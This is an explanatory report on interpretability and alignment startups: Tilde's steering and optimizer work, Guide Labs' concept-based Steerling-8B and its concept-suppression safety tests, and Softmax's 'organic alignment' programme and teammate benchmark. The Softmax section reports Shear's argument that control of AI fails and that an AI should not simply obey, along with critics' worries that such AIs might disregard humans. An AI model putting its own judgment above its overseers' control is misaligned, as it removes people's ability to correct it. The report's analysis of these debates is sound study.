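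To find better customers, Tilde's team was searching for problems at other companies, particularly failures that a simple text search can't detect. For example, a filter based on regular expressions can't easily detect that a chatbot is being condescending. But Tilde would find it equally hard to prove to the customer that its steering had worked.

Better models could also shrink this market. Marks guessed that larger models would follow long instructions well enough for Benchify's problem to disappear, but he wondered whether steering might still be useful against jailbreaks. Tilde is not known to have turned the Benchify study into any product.

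### From steering models to training them

Most of Tilde's known work since then concerns how to design and train models. Some of it began as research tools. Simplify credits Tilde with Activault, a tool that makes storing activations four to eight times cheaper. Even a small model's activations can take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so at two bytes per number, storing the activations from three layers for a billion tokens would take about 25 terabytes.

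Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, an aggregator page, lists a study of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A text of 10,000 tokens requires about 50 million comparisons between tokens, and sparse attention saves computation by making only some of them. Tilde analyzed the inner workings of models that use sparse attention and reported new attention patterns, better performance and hidden "attention sinks". A sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little meaning, apparently because the model's attention has to go somewhere. The study fits Tilde's purpose because it examines how a design works internally in order to improve it.

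MoMoE, Tilde's open-source software for mixture-of-experts models, is further from interpretability. Such a model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router chooses a set S of experts for a token x, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S

where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. With 64 experts and eight chosen for each token, only an eighth of them do any work on that token. The model can therefore store much more than an ordinary model that does the same amount of calculation.

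In practice, computers waste some of this saving. Graphics processors handle tokens in blocks, and the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. If a block holds 128 tokens and an expert receives 130, the processor has to run two blocks, and 126 of the 256 places are empty. Memory is also a problem during training, because the software stores each expert's intermediate results so that it can later work out how to correct the parameters. If a token uses eight experts, the software has to store eight sets of results.

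Software like MoMoE saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed during training. It can also combine several operations into one, so the processor doesn't have to write each result to memory and read it back. Recalculating takes time, but moving data is often slower, so a well-designed program can save memory and still run faster.

According to Distill Intelligence, MoMoE increases throughput (the number of tokens a computer processes per second) by up to 70% when a model is in use and up to 20% in training, and uses up to 90% less memory than existing software. At those maximums, a 30-day training run would take 25 days, and a company using a model would pay about 41% less for the computing behind each token. These gains come from different measurements, so a user probably would not get all of them at once. Other developers later released faster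 training software, which by their own measurements ran between 1.87 and 4.04 times as fast as MoMoE and a similar package.

In 2026 Tilde moved on to optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Backlist's *tilde research just found a massive flaw in the muon optimizer*, a post circulating by May 2026, reports that Muon, which was used to train the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5, permanently disables more than 25% of the neurons in one part of a network early in training. Tilde built an alternative called Aurora to prevent this.

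The mathematics shows how such damage could happen. Muon adjusts each update so that, as nearly as possible, its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose an update has four rows, one for each neuron, and two columns:

| Neuron | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The columns meet the requirement, but neurons C and D receive no update. When a matrix has more rows than columns, controlling the columns does not guarantee each row a fair share of the update. A neuron that starts with small updates could keep getting them and never become useful.

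*Aurora Optimizer Revealed* adds that Tilde tested Aurora by training a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and that Aurora set a record in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The article is a weak source, and both claims are unconfirmed. Even a confirmed gain at 1.1 billion parameters might not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

### A pivot or the original plan

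Tilde never presented itself purely as a safety company. Its undated job advertisement, *ML Researcher*, promises "paradigm shifts in throughput, performance, and safety" from understanding models, and Built In quotes its aim of making AI "maximally safe and performant". According to Distill Intelligence's summary, Tilde's position piece on interpretability argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes new designs and capabilities possible. If Tilde held that view from the start, studying attention and repairing optimizers were natural next steps.

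Tilde's emphasis has changed, however. Another of its job advertisements, *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)*, from about July 2025, introduces a lab working on interpretability, new architectures and "pretraining science" (the study of a model's first and largest stage of training) to "advance the frontier of intelligence". The researcher's tasks still include controlling models, but the introduction does not mention safety. Tilde was still using this wording in February 2026.

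Tilde changed its product much more than its purpose. It went from controlling customers' existing models to improving how people train new ones. No customer is known to have pushed it in that direction, although the team may have learned from the Benchify study that steering was hard to sell. MoMoE fits the founding idea least, because it speeds up calculations that nobody needs to interpret. But a small lab needs cheap training to experiment with new designs, so Tilde may have written MoMoE for its own use first.

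The objection to this plan is that understanding a model better can make AI more capable without making it safer. If a researcher discovers that a quarter of a network's neurons are idle and publishes a way to revive them, every developer can train a stronger model on the same budget. The discovery doesn't show whether that model will pursue the goals its users intend, and it may leave less time to find out. Conjecture promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities for roughly this reason, while Tilde recruits people by offering them the chance to advance it.

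Tilde is not known to have replied. A defender could point out that cheaper training also helps safety researchers, who usually have less money than the frontier labs, and that a company of ten people probably adds little to what those labs would discover anyway. Other developers quickly overtook MoMoE, which supports the second point, but that point is awkward for a company that hopes its discoveries will matter. A stronger answer to the objection would be for Tilde to also use its methods to detect or correct unwanted goals, but it appears to have published little work of that kind since the Benchify study.

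Goodfire, a much richer interpretability company, has also widened its aims. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it announced a $150 million round at a $1.25 billion valuation and described opening the "black box" to understand and edit models. Editing could mean removing a dangerous behaviour or improving a useful one. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. A lab could want such a company for safety, performance or both.

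Two companies are too few to establish a general drift, but there is a commercial reason to expect one. A customer who spends $1 million a month running a model can see on the next bill whether new software has saved $400,000, but can't easily see the value of preventing a harmful action. An interpretability company that needs sales soon will therefore find savings much easier to sell. However, Tilde gave MoMoE away, so it has not shown that it can collect a share of the savings.

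### Money and present state

The amount Tilde has raised is unconfirmed. Distill Intelligence lists an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, with Forgepoint Capital, Soma Capital, Timeless, Bain Capital Ventures and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Simplify also names Khosla as a backer but gives no total. Neither is a first-hand source, and Distill Intelligence mixes in news about a Latvian language-technology company also called Tilde, and about Tilde.run, an unrelated service for testing AI agents.

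*Seed funding round for Tildei raising $6M in October 2024* (Startup Intros, 2024) lists Susa Ventures as the lead investor, along with individuals including Balaji Srinivasan and Jason Lemkin. None of these investors is on the list for the $8 million round, so "Tildei" may well be a different company, and adding the two sums would be a mistake.

If the $8 million figure is right, it would pay ten people $200,000 a year each for four years, but a company that also trains models to test its ideas would use it up sooner. Aurora is Tilde's latest known release. No source names a paying customer or reports any revenue.

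## Guide Labs: selling a language model built to be interpretable

Guide Labs trains its own language model and builds the explanations into it, so a customer who wants the explanations must also adopt the model. This is harder to sell than a tool that explains a model the customer already uses. The founders, Julius Adebayo and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, chose this approach because they had concluded from research, some of it their own, that such tools are unreliable.

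### Explanations that survive a broken model

Adebayo had studied feature attribution methods, which are meant to show which parts of an input most affected a model's output. For a photograph of a bird, such a method might highlight the beak and wings. In 2018 he and his colleagues published a simple test of these methods. They replaced some of a model's trained weights with random numbers and generated the explanation again. The damaged model could no longer recognise birds, so the explanation should have changed a lot, but with some popular methods it barely changed. A method can produce a plausible explanation just by tracing the bird's outline, which is in the photograph whatever the model has learned.

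*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, revised March 2026) extends the criticism to sparse autoencoders. The essay cites research in which autoencoders with random parts matched fully trained ones on several standard tests, and in which different random starts produced different features. Probes have another weakness. A probe can find an applicant's age in a lending model's activations even if the model doesn't use it.

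The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), also describes a problem with removing words. A researcher can test how much a word in a prompt mattered by replacing it with a blank and seeing how the model's answer changes. But an ordinary model wasn't trained on blanks, so its answer may change only because the input is unfamiliar.

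Adebayo argues that ordinary training rewards correct predictions but does not constrain how a model organises what it has learned, so a tool that tries to explain the model afterwards has to assume an organisation that may not exist. He concludes that developers should train the model to have the structure that the explanation needs. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows only that particular methods fail particular tests. A better method might still work on ordinarily trained models, and Adebayo accepts that feature attribution can be informative when the user knows how the model was trained.

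Much of the design came from Ismail's research. A concept bottleneck model, an older idea, first scores a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores. For example, a mushroom classifier might score "white gills" and "ring on the stem" before predicting the species. Ismail and her colleagues adapted this to generative models, which need far more information than any list of named concepts can hold. They added a second channel for whatever the named concepts leave out, and trained it to carry different information from the first. Steerling-8B, the model Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies the same design to language.

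### Labelling a trillion tokens

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a Guide Labs demonstration in which the model received a complaint from a tenant whose landlord would not return a security deposit. The model suggested legal action and an attorney specialising in landlord-tenant law. While it wrote, a concept named "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" was active.

Guide Labs defined that concept before it trained the model. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each and had an existing language model tag every chunk. A chunk from a tenants' forum might get the tags "security deposit", "rental dispute" and "withheld deposit". Tagging all the chunks produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, and the team discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named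 the remaining clusters, and further rounds of merging reduced them to a little over 33,000 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label the whole training set, around 11 billion chunks.

The labels vary in quality. On new text, a language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. People who saw only the words most typical of a concept recognised a clear idea in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. The names therefore usually describe the evidence sensibly, though many concepts are not sharply defined.

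### From blanks to words

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, whereas most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. It is trained to restore random tokens that have been replaced with blanks. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in from highest confidence to lowest, using the earlier text and the tokens already in the block.

For each blank, the model's layers produce a list of numbers, h, which an ordinary model would convert directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first rewrites the list as a sum:

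h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, adds up the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is, from 0 to 1. The second part, u, does the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model forms for itself during training. The residual, ε, is whatever those two parts miss. Because the conversion to scores is linear, each token's score splits into the same parts:

score of token y = k·w + u·w + ε·w

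where w is the list of weights for that token. Suppose that the model is filling the blank in "You should contact your ___" and is choosing between "attorney" and "bank". With invented numbers, the scores might break down like this:

| Part of h | Activity | Adds to "attorney" | Adds to "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord Legal Relations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Household Payments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
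| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Residual | – | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | – | 6.0 | 4.7 |

If these were the only two candidates, "attorney" would have a probability of about 79%, and the table shows that it leads because of the legal concept.

Since ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original h. Rewriting h this way therefore changes no prediction, and the residual could still carry nearly all the information the model uses. To discourage this, Guide Labs randomly drops parts of the residual during training, which causes a model that depends on it to make mistakes. One training penalty also pushes the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss, and another discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

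Training also has to connect each named concept to the right text. The labels cover whole chunks, so they show that a chunk is about tenancy law but not which words are. The model gives each masked token a probability of expressing the concept, and training compares the label with the probability that at least one of them does:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three tokens at 0.5 each give 0.875, which would count as a fairly good match for a chunk labelled with the concept. Early in training, the correct labels often replace the model's own guesses, partly to prevent concept leakage, in which a concept's activity comes to carry information not covered by its name.

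### Tracing an answer and changing it

Someone who wants to know where the advice about an attorney came from can look in three places. The first is the prompt. Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanks, so the software can gradually change each word of the prompt from a blank to the real word and measure how the score for "attorney" changes. "Landlord" and "deposit" would probably matter most. The second is the concept table, added up over a whole chunk of the answer.

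The third is the training data. The software turns the chunk into a list of numbers and retrieves the training chunks with the most similar lists, which might include a forum thread about deposits. This finds texts that resemble the answer, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim those texts influenced it. The company's marketing has been less careful. Its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), refers to the training data that "drove the output", and Adebayo's essay makes a similar claim. In one of the company's own examples, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the retrieved passages included two that do not look like the source of the proof: one about disproving statements by counterexample and one that mentioned "changing culture through language".

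The simplest way to turn a concept down is to subtract its contribution. In the table above, subtracting the legal concept would leave "attorney" with 2.4 and "bank" with 3.8, and the probability of "attorney" would fall to about 20%. But many concepts lower the scores of some tokens, so subtracting such a concept raises those scores. When the team subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The released method subtracts only where the concept was raising a score, and it pushes the model's earlier layers away from the concept.

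To turn a concept up, the software adds the concept's direction to the model's activity at every blank, starting several layers before the concept table. It sets the strength separately for each concept:

strength = target ÷ (largest increase that one unit of the concept gives any token)

With a target of 6, a concept that can raise some token's score by 3 gets a strength of 2, and a weaker one that can raise a score by only 1.5 gets a strength of 4.

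Steering did not work well at first. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength, because the model had never encountered such interference. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to it. A language model judged the results on 72 concepts, scoring from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for the quality of the writing. The extra training raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.148. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 1.156 on the model before this training, so steering has not clearly outperformed prompting as a way to add a subject. Nguyen's earlier test, in which steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the writing quality, did not include a comparison with prompting.

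### How capable the model is

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run used 320 A100 processors for about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $320,000, so a small company can afford to build such a model. The estimate excludes data labelling, experiments and later training.

At launch, Guide Labs claimed that its performance was within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a company summary with the same title as the technical report, compares the models by computing power instead:

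| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores 89% of the other six models' average of 57.8, which is probably the basis of the claim that it has about 90% of existing models' capability. Compared with individual models, it ranges from 77% of OLMo 2's score to 107% of LLaMA2's. Guide Labs also writes that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. It is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about as much compute as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the closest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model, but without a concept layer.

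Guide Labs took the other models' scores from published reports, so the test conditions may have differed. OLMo 2 scored 79.8 on one set of science questions where every other model scored between 46 and 53, which suggests that they sometimes did. The "existing models" are small open models released between 2023 and early 2025, and none is close in capability to what a business could rent from a frontier lab in 2026.

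A chatbot also needs further training to follow instructions. The version with that training, which customers would talk to, compares less well with other models. It averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, against 37.4 for DeepSeek, 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for LLaMA3. Its score was about 74% of the average across the five models in that comparison.

### The cost of interpretability at larger scale

If a concept layer held back large models more than small ones, it would be useless to anyone who wants the best available model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained many small left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. They varied the amount of computing about a thousandfold and found that the layer reduced performance by about the same small amount at every scale they tested.

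Part of the reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B, and it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model.

The results from the small models also implied a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual figure was 2.72. The model was slightly worse than forecast, roughly as if it had 12% more options to choose between for each token, but the forecast was respectable for such a large jump in scale. The team does not report a second eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts, so how much the concept layer worsens performance at full size is an estimate. LLaDA's lead may come from its additional training and different data, or partly from the lack of a concept layer.

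The report's more surprising claim is that models become easier to understand as they grow. Madsen and colleagues used four measures, all of which improved with scale:

- The error in detecting named concepts was 0.002 for Steerling-8B. This is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0027. The launch post has a more useful figure of 96.2%, roughly the chance that the model ranks a text containing a concept above one without it.
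- The overlap between named and unnamed concepts was 1.55, and lower is better. It fell with scale among the small models but rose sharply late in the main training run. Further training brought it down again. Instruction training then raised it to 2.86, so the chatbot version has the most tangled concepts of the three.
- The share of each prediction that comes from concepts was 88%, up from the 84% reported at launch.
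- The match between a concept's name and the words it most encourages was 3.77 out of 5, as judged by a language model.

The 88% includes the unnamed concepts. In the invented example, concepts supply 88% of the score for "attorney", but named ones supply only 68%. A model could do well on this measure even if unnamed concepts supplied most of the score. Guide Labs has interpreted some of the unnamed concepts afterwards, including one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. That may be good research, but the company set out to avoid labelling concepts after the fact.

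### Whether a readable concept is the true cause

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the main doubt soon after the launch, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*. The reader described the model as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its last step, and warned that training the concepts to match labels might make the model look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions.

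In Guide Labs' design, a named concept causes the output in a narrow sense. Its contribution is one of the numbers that add up to the score, so removing it changes the score by exactly that amount. An explanation from an ordinary autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, because the original model never used the autoencoder's features to compute anything.

But the concept table is the last step of a long calculation, and the layers before it are as opaque as those in any other model. Suppose a bank's model reads a loan application and writes "declined", and the table shows a large contribution from "Credit Risk". The earlier layers may have activated that concept because of missed payments or the applicant's surname. The table would look the same in both cases. Tracing the prompt could show that the surname strongly affected the answer, but then the concept's name would have added little.

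A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to a prediction would be calculated exactly, but its name would still mislead. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore makes accurate names a separate condition. The concepts must also take part in the calculation, account for a stated share of the prediction, and predict what happens when someone changes them, and they must be changed only in ways that training has covered. The report adds that meeting these conditions does not make the whole model understandable.

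One of the company's demonstrations shows why the condition about names matters. Asked to describe a computer scientist, the chatbot wrote about a man. Staff then suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", a name that doesn't suggest gender, and the new description was gender-neutral. They presented this as a reason to be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring, but neutral wording in one description is very little evidence of how the model would rank a hundred applicants.

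Outsiders could test these claims, because Guide Labs has released the model's weights. For example, they could give the model loan applications that differ only in the applicant's surname and check whether the named concepts explain any difference in its answers. No independent test of this kind is known. The benchmark scores, interpretability measures and steering results all come from the company.

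### Lenders, publishers and laboratories

Guide Labs has described several groups of possible buyers, and when it announced its funding it mentioned models that assess home loans, job applicants and patients. A regulated lender could use the concept table to list its reasons for refusing a loan, and could suppress a concept it is not allowed to use, such as ethnicity. However, information about ethnicity could still affect the decision through the applicant's surname, an unnamed concept or the residual. The lender would need evidence that the prohibited factor had no effect by any route. For structured data such as income and missed payments, it can already use simple statistical models that are easy to read.

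Suppression is better suited to controlling harmful content. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tests on prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. Staff suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers, or replaced the model's concept activity with the pattern for "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this beat ordinary retraining on 10,000 corrective examples, but the retrained model was a different one, a version of LLaMA.

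A service could use the second technique only after something had identified the prompt as harmful, a job Aligned AI gave to a separate evaluator. Guide Labs also didn't report how many harmless prompts the controlled model refused. A chatbot that still answers 29% of dangerous requests would need other protection anyway. The technique's advantage is speed, since a customer could switch off a newly discovered problem the same day without collecting examples.

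The same post suggests using the search of the training data to check for copyright problems. If a model reproduces a passage from a novel, the search could find the original, and the company could see its legal exposure. This should work for close copying, where what matters is how similar the texts are. A match would be much weaker evidence in a dispute about whether a book had influenced an answer that looks original.

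Scientific models are the least developed of these markets, though Ismail previously worked on interpretable models of proteins, and Guide Labs cites protein property prediction as a demonstration of its approach. A drug company might pay to learn which biological features led a model to propose a molecule. Guide Labs has not released such a product, which would be much like what Leap Labs offers, except that Guide Labs would have to train a new model.

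### Clarity

In June 2026 the company launched Clarity, a chat service for exploring the model's explanations. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) demonstrates it with a question about African fauna. A panel beside the answer lists concepts such as wildlife, and the user can click on a passage to see the concepts behind it and similar chunks of training data. A steering button lets the user search for the concept "Marine Sea Life", strengthen it, and compare a new answer about fish with the original. Plant and Guo concede that rewording the prompt can often achieve the same thing, and they consider suppressing concepts more useful.

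Guide Labs' home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, promotes Clarity as a way to understand which part of a prompt is responsible for an output. Clarity could not do this at launch. Plant and Guo listed the feature among those planned for the following months, and it is unconfirmed whether the company has added it.

Clarity runs on the instruction-trained version of Steerling-8B. It cannot explain an answer from ChatGPT or Claude, because those models have no concept layer to read. A business would have to replace a far more capable model with Steerling-8B, at least for the tasks where it needs explanations. The founders' original decision therefore limits the market to buyers who value an explanation more than the best answer.

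Unlike Tilde, which changed course, Guide Labs kept its original product and added a chat window. In February anyone could download the base model, while Clarity is a hosted research preview, open by invitation. Guide Labs also plans an API, which would let customers' own software send requests to the model, and Madsen and colleagues credit a member of the team with building one for Clarity. In the launch post, Guide Labs invites companies to develop interpretable AI for their own fields as partners, which suggests that the first revenue might come from custom projects. The post gives no price and names no partner or paying customer.

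### Money and present state

Guide Labs announced a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital. Press reports give $9 million, almost certainly the same sum rounded down. The other investors included Tectonic Ventures, Lombard Street Ventures, Pioneer Fund, Y Combinator, E14 Fund and several individuals. Guide Labs' funding is better documented than that of Aligned AI, Conjecture or Tilde.

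The date is less certain, because some accounts give November 2024, others give December 2025, and the company's announcement is undated. The announcement fits the earlier date better. In it, the company presents a model with about a billion parameters as an achievement and hopes to scale up from there, which would have been odd two months before it released a model eight times as large. Nothing suggests that there were two rounds, so the figures should not be added together.

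The technical report lists nine people. If each cost $200,000 a year and the company spent another $1 million a year on computing, $9.3 million would last from November 2024 until early 2028. The report's argument that interpretability scales well is a reason to build a much larger model, but that would use up the money sooner.

The company was still active in the summer of 2026. It released Clarity, its latest known product, in June, and the technical report is dated August. No revenue figure has been published.

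## Softmax: from alignment research to a platform for game-playing agents

Softmax began with a theory about how groups of living things hold together. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin presented the company in San Francisco in spring 2025, when it had about ten people and described itself as part research lab, part business. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, Bloomin had spent two decades building infrastructure at Google, Facebook and Asana. Goldstein had co-founded the travel site Hipmunk and then researched cell signalling in Michael Levin's lab at Tufts University. Shear had co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023.

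### Alignment among peers

Softmax uses the term "organic alignment" for agents coming to share goals as peers, without control from above. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast recorded in July 2025, Shear gives the example of the human body, where similar cells take on different roles and together act as one mostly coherent being. He sees the same pattern in ant colonies and forests.

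Shear contrasts this with what most AI developers mean by alignment, which is getting a system to follow written rules or do what its user wants. He considers that a way of controlling a tool. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he argues that control fails in every case. A powerful tool is dangerous even if people can control it, because some of them will use it badly. If the system is a being rather than a tool, then steering it without letting it steer back is slavery, and a being that doesn't care about people is a threat. The only good outcome he sees is an AI that cares about people.

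Shear also describes alignment as a process that never ends. Families stay together because their members keep adjusting to one another, and people sometimes discover that they were wrong about what is right. An AI that had learned a fixed set of rules could do neither. He compares it to a child who only follows rules, and thinks such a child would grow up to be dangerous.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, agreed in the same conversation that nobody should fix a set of values forever. But he distinguished this from the technical question of how to get an AI to carry out an instruction without doing something else. Shear replied that an instruction only describes a goal, so the AI has to work out what the speaker meant and which actions would achieve it. This matters for Softmax's later work because researchers can use a game to train and measure the ability to guess what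 others want.

At its launch, Softmax argued that control works less well as an AI becomes stronger, whereas an organically aligned AI gets better at staying aligned as it gets smarter. The company also pointed out that evolution has mostly relied on organic alignment. An early critic thought this was weak evidence because evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so the alternative was never tried.

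### Why would it care about people?

Softmax's central claim is that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with each other also stay aligned with people. The difficulty is that agents' reasons for cooperating with each other may not extend to people. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and depend on the same heart and lungs, so a cell that harms the body usually harms itself. People also benefit from cooperating with each other, because they are roughly equal in strength and need one another's work. A very capable AI that could copy itself and build its own machines might cooperate perfectly with its copies but gain nothing from cooperating with people.

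A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a LessWrong post by a researcher whom Softmax had funded, suggested that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the greater whole instead of useful parts of it. The commenter could find nothing from Softmax that addressed this risk, and noted that human societies, which align organically, have also produced Stalin and Mao.

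Human history also raises a problem for the central claim, because people cooperate with each other on an enormous scale and still run factory farms. On the Complex Systems podcast, Shear said that once humans had language and took over the planet, any other creature had "better hope" to be inside the thing that humans like. If AI systems became the stronger group, people would be in the same position as those animals.

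Under the same LessWrong post, a reply written on Softmax's behalf partly addresses this. Someone else had asked how the approach could produce an AI that follows a specification precisely, and the respondent said that it could not and was not meant to. They argued that any written account of goodness will be wrong somewhere, and that a superintelligent AI would eventually reach the situations where it is wrong. They said an AI that simply obeys would be no safer, because it would also carry out people's bad commands. On this view, the only stable outcome is an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation, depends on it, and on reflection wants it to flourish.

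That explains what Softmax hopes to build, but not why a much stronger AI would go on depending on people. If it stopped depending on them, it would need another reason to keep caring about them. The questioner also wasn't convinced that one has to choose between an AI that reliably follows a specification and one that endorses its goals on reflection, and thought an AI could do both.

Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, raised cancer as an example of failed alignment, in which a cell multiplies at the body's expense. Shear also used the comparison in an online exchange around the launch, writing that organic alignment fails like cancer and control from above fails like a coup. Bodies survive because most cells are good at staying aligned and an immune system deals with the rest. He considers an AI already cancerous if it tries to grow until it is the only power. His critic answered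 that an immune system helps only if defenders can keep up with attackers, and that the plan gives a false sense of security if attack is much easier.

Shear takes the danger seriously. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of extinction, although he disagrees with parts of it. Liron Shapira, who covered the endorsement on his podcast Doom Debates, shares the worry but is not convinced that Softmax's approach is likely to work.

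*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lends support to the idea that AI should learn among others. It argues that developers train powerful agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but the agents change that world once they are in use, so their training no longer fits it. This supports Softmax's view of the problem but does not show that its solution works.

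### Agents that must not settle too soon

Softmax's first technical programme used multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in an environment where each one's actions affect the others. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), a summary of an interview Shear gave on 24 June 2025, describes small, classic agents learning in large simulations. These agents were not language models. Shear argued that language models have little or no self and mostly reflect their users back at them, so they would have been an odd choice for studying how a self learns to belong to a group.

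Softmax first needed better software, because existing tools could not handle worlds full of learning agents well at a large scale. In such a world, every action changes what the other agents see next, whereas a developer training a language model can prepare the text in advance and process it in parallel.

The harder problem was that agents settle too early on fixed behaviour. Suppose two agents can each pick berries alone for 3 points or try to lift a heavy gate. If both lift, each gets 10 points, but an agent that lifts alone gets nothing. If the other agent lifts with probability p, lifting earns 10p points on average, which beats picking berries only when p is above 0.3. If untrained agents lift 20% of the time, lifting earns an average of 2 points, so both agents learn to pick berries and never learn to lift together, which would earn each of them more than three times as much.

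One standard remedy is a formula called softmax, which shares its name with the company. It turns an agent's estimates of what its actions will earn into probabilities of choosing them:

P(lift) = e^(L/T) / (e^(L/T) + e^(B/T))

Here L and B are the estimated rewards for lifting and for berries, and T, the temperature, sets how often the agent tries the option that looks worse. With L = 2, B = 3 and a temperature of 0.2, each agent lifts less than 1% of the time, so the pair keeps picking berries. At a temperature of 5, each lifts 45% of the time. Lifting now earns 4.5 on average, so the agents' estimates for lifting rise, and the pair ends up lifting about 68% of the time. The drawback is that the agents still pick berries on the other turns, even though they have found something better.

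It is unconfirmed whether Softmax used this remedy. According to TBPN Digest, the company wanted its agents to keep "converging but not converged" long enough to explore many kinds of social behaviour, and expected to achieve this by designing environments carefully instead of adding computing power. Agents that settle too soon learn their current task without learning how to deal with others. In the example, a pair that had memorised when to lift might fail as soon as one of them got a new partner.

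Shear also distinguished whether a system has the capacity to align with others from whether it does so, two questions he thinks the field confuses. Almost every child is born with the capacity, but not every child grows up to use it. This distinction helps in judging the benchmark that Softmax built next.

### Rating a teammate

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a set of games that measure how well an AI agent works with others. A developer submits a policy, the program that decides what an agent does. Softmax puts policies into random teams and gives each team a single score. A policy does well if its teams tend to outperform other teams, regardless of which other policies are on them.

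The rating has a name borrowed from sports statistics, value over replacement, and Softmax's *CoGames*, the documentation for the software, defines it in this way:

value over replacement = average team score with the policy − average team score without it

Suppose three sets of teams play six matches each, with invented scores:

| Teams | Scores in six matches | Average | Value over replacement |
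|---|---|---|---|
| Without a new policy | 36, 44, 39, 41, 43, 37 | 40 | – |
| With policy X | 52, 38, 47, 55, 41, 49 | 47 | +7 |
| With policy Y | 30, 36, 33, 41, 28, 36 | 34 | −6 |

Policy Y might be the best miner in the league and still get a negative rating, because it blocks the route its teammates need. A contest that counted each agent's own ore would have ranked it first. A precise rating takes many matches, though, because scores vary so much. X's seven-point advantage has a standard error of about three points, and reducing that to half a point would take roughly 200 matches of each kind.

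New policies started in a qualifying pool and moved up to a competition pool if they scored above a threshold. A policy's rating therefore depended on which other policies had entered. If most of the pool ran Softmax's simple starter programs, a policy could rise by adapting to them, and might work poorly with other partners.

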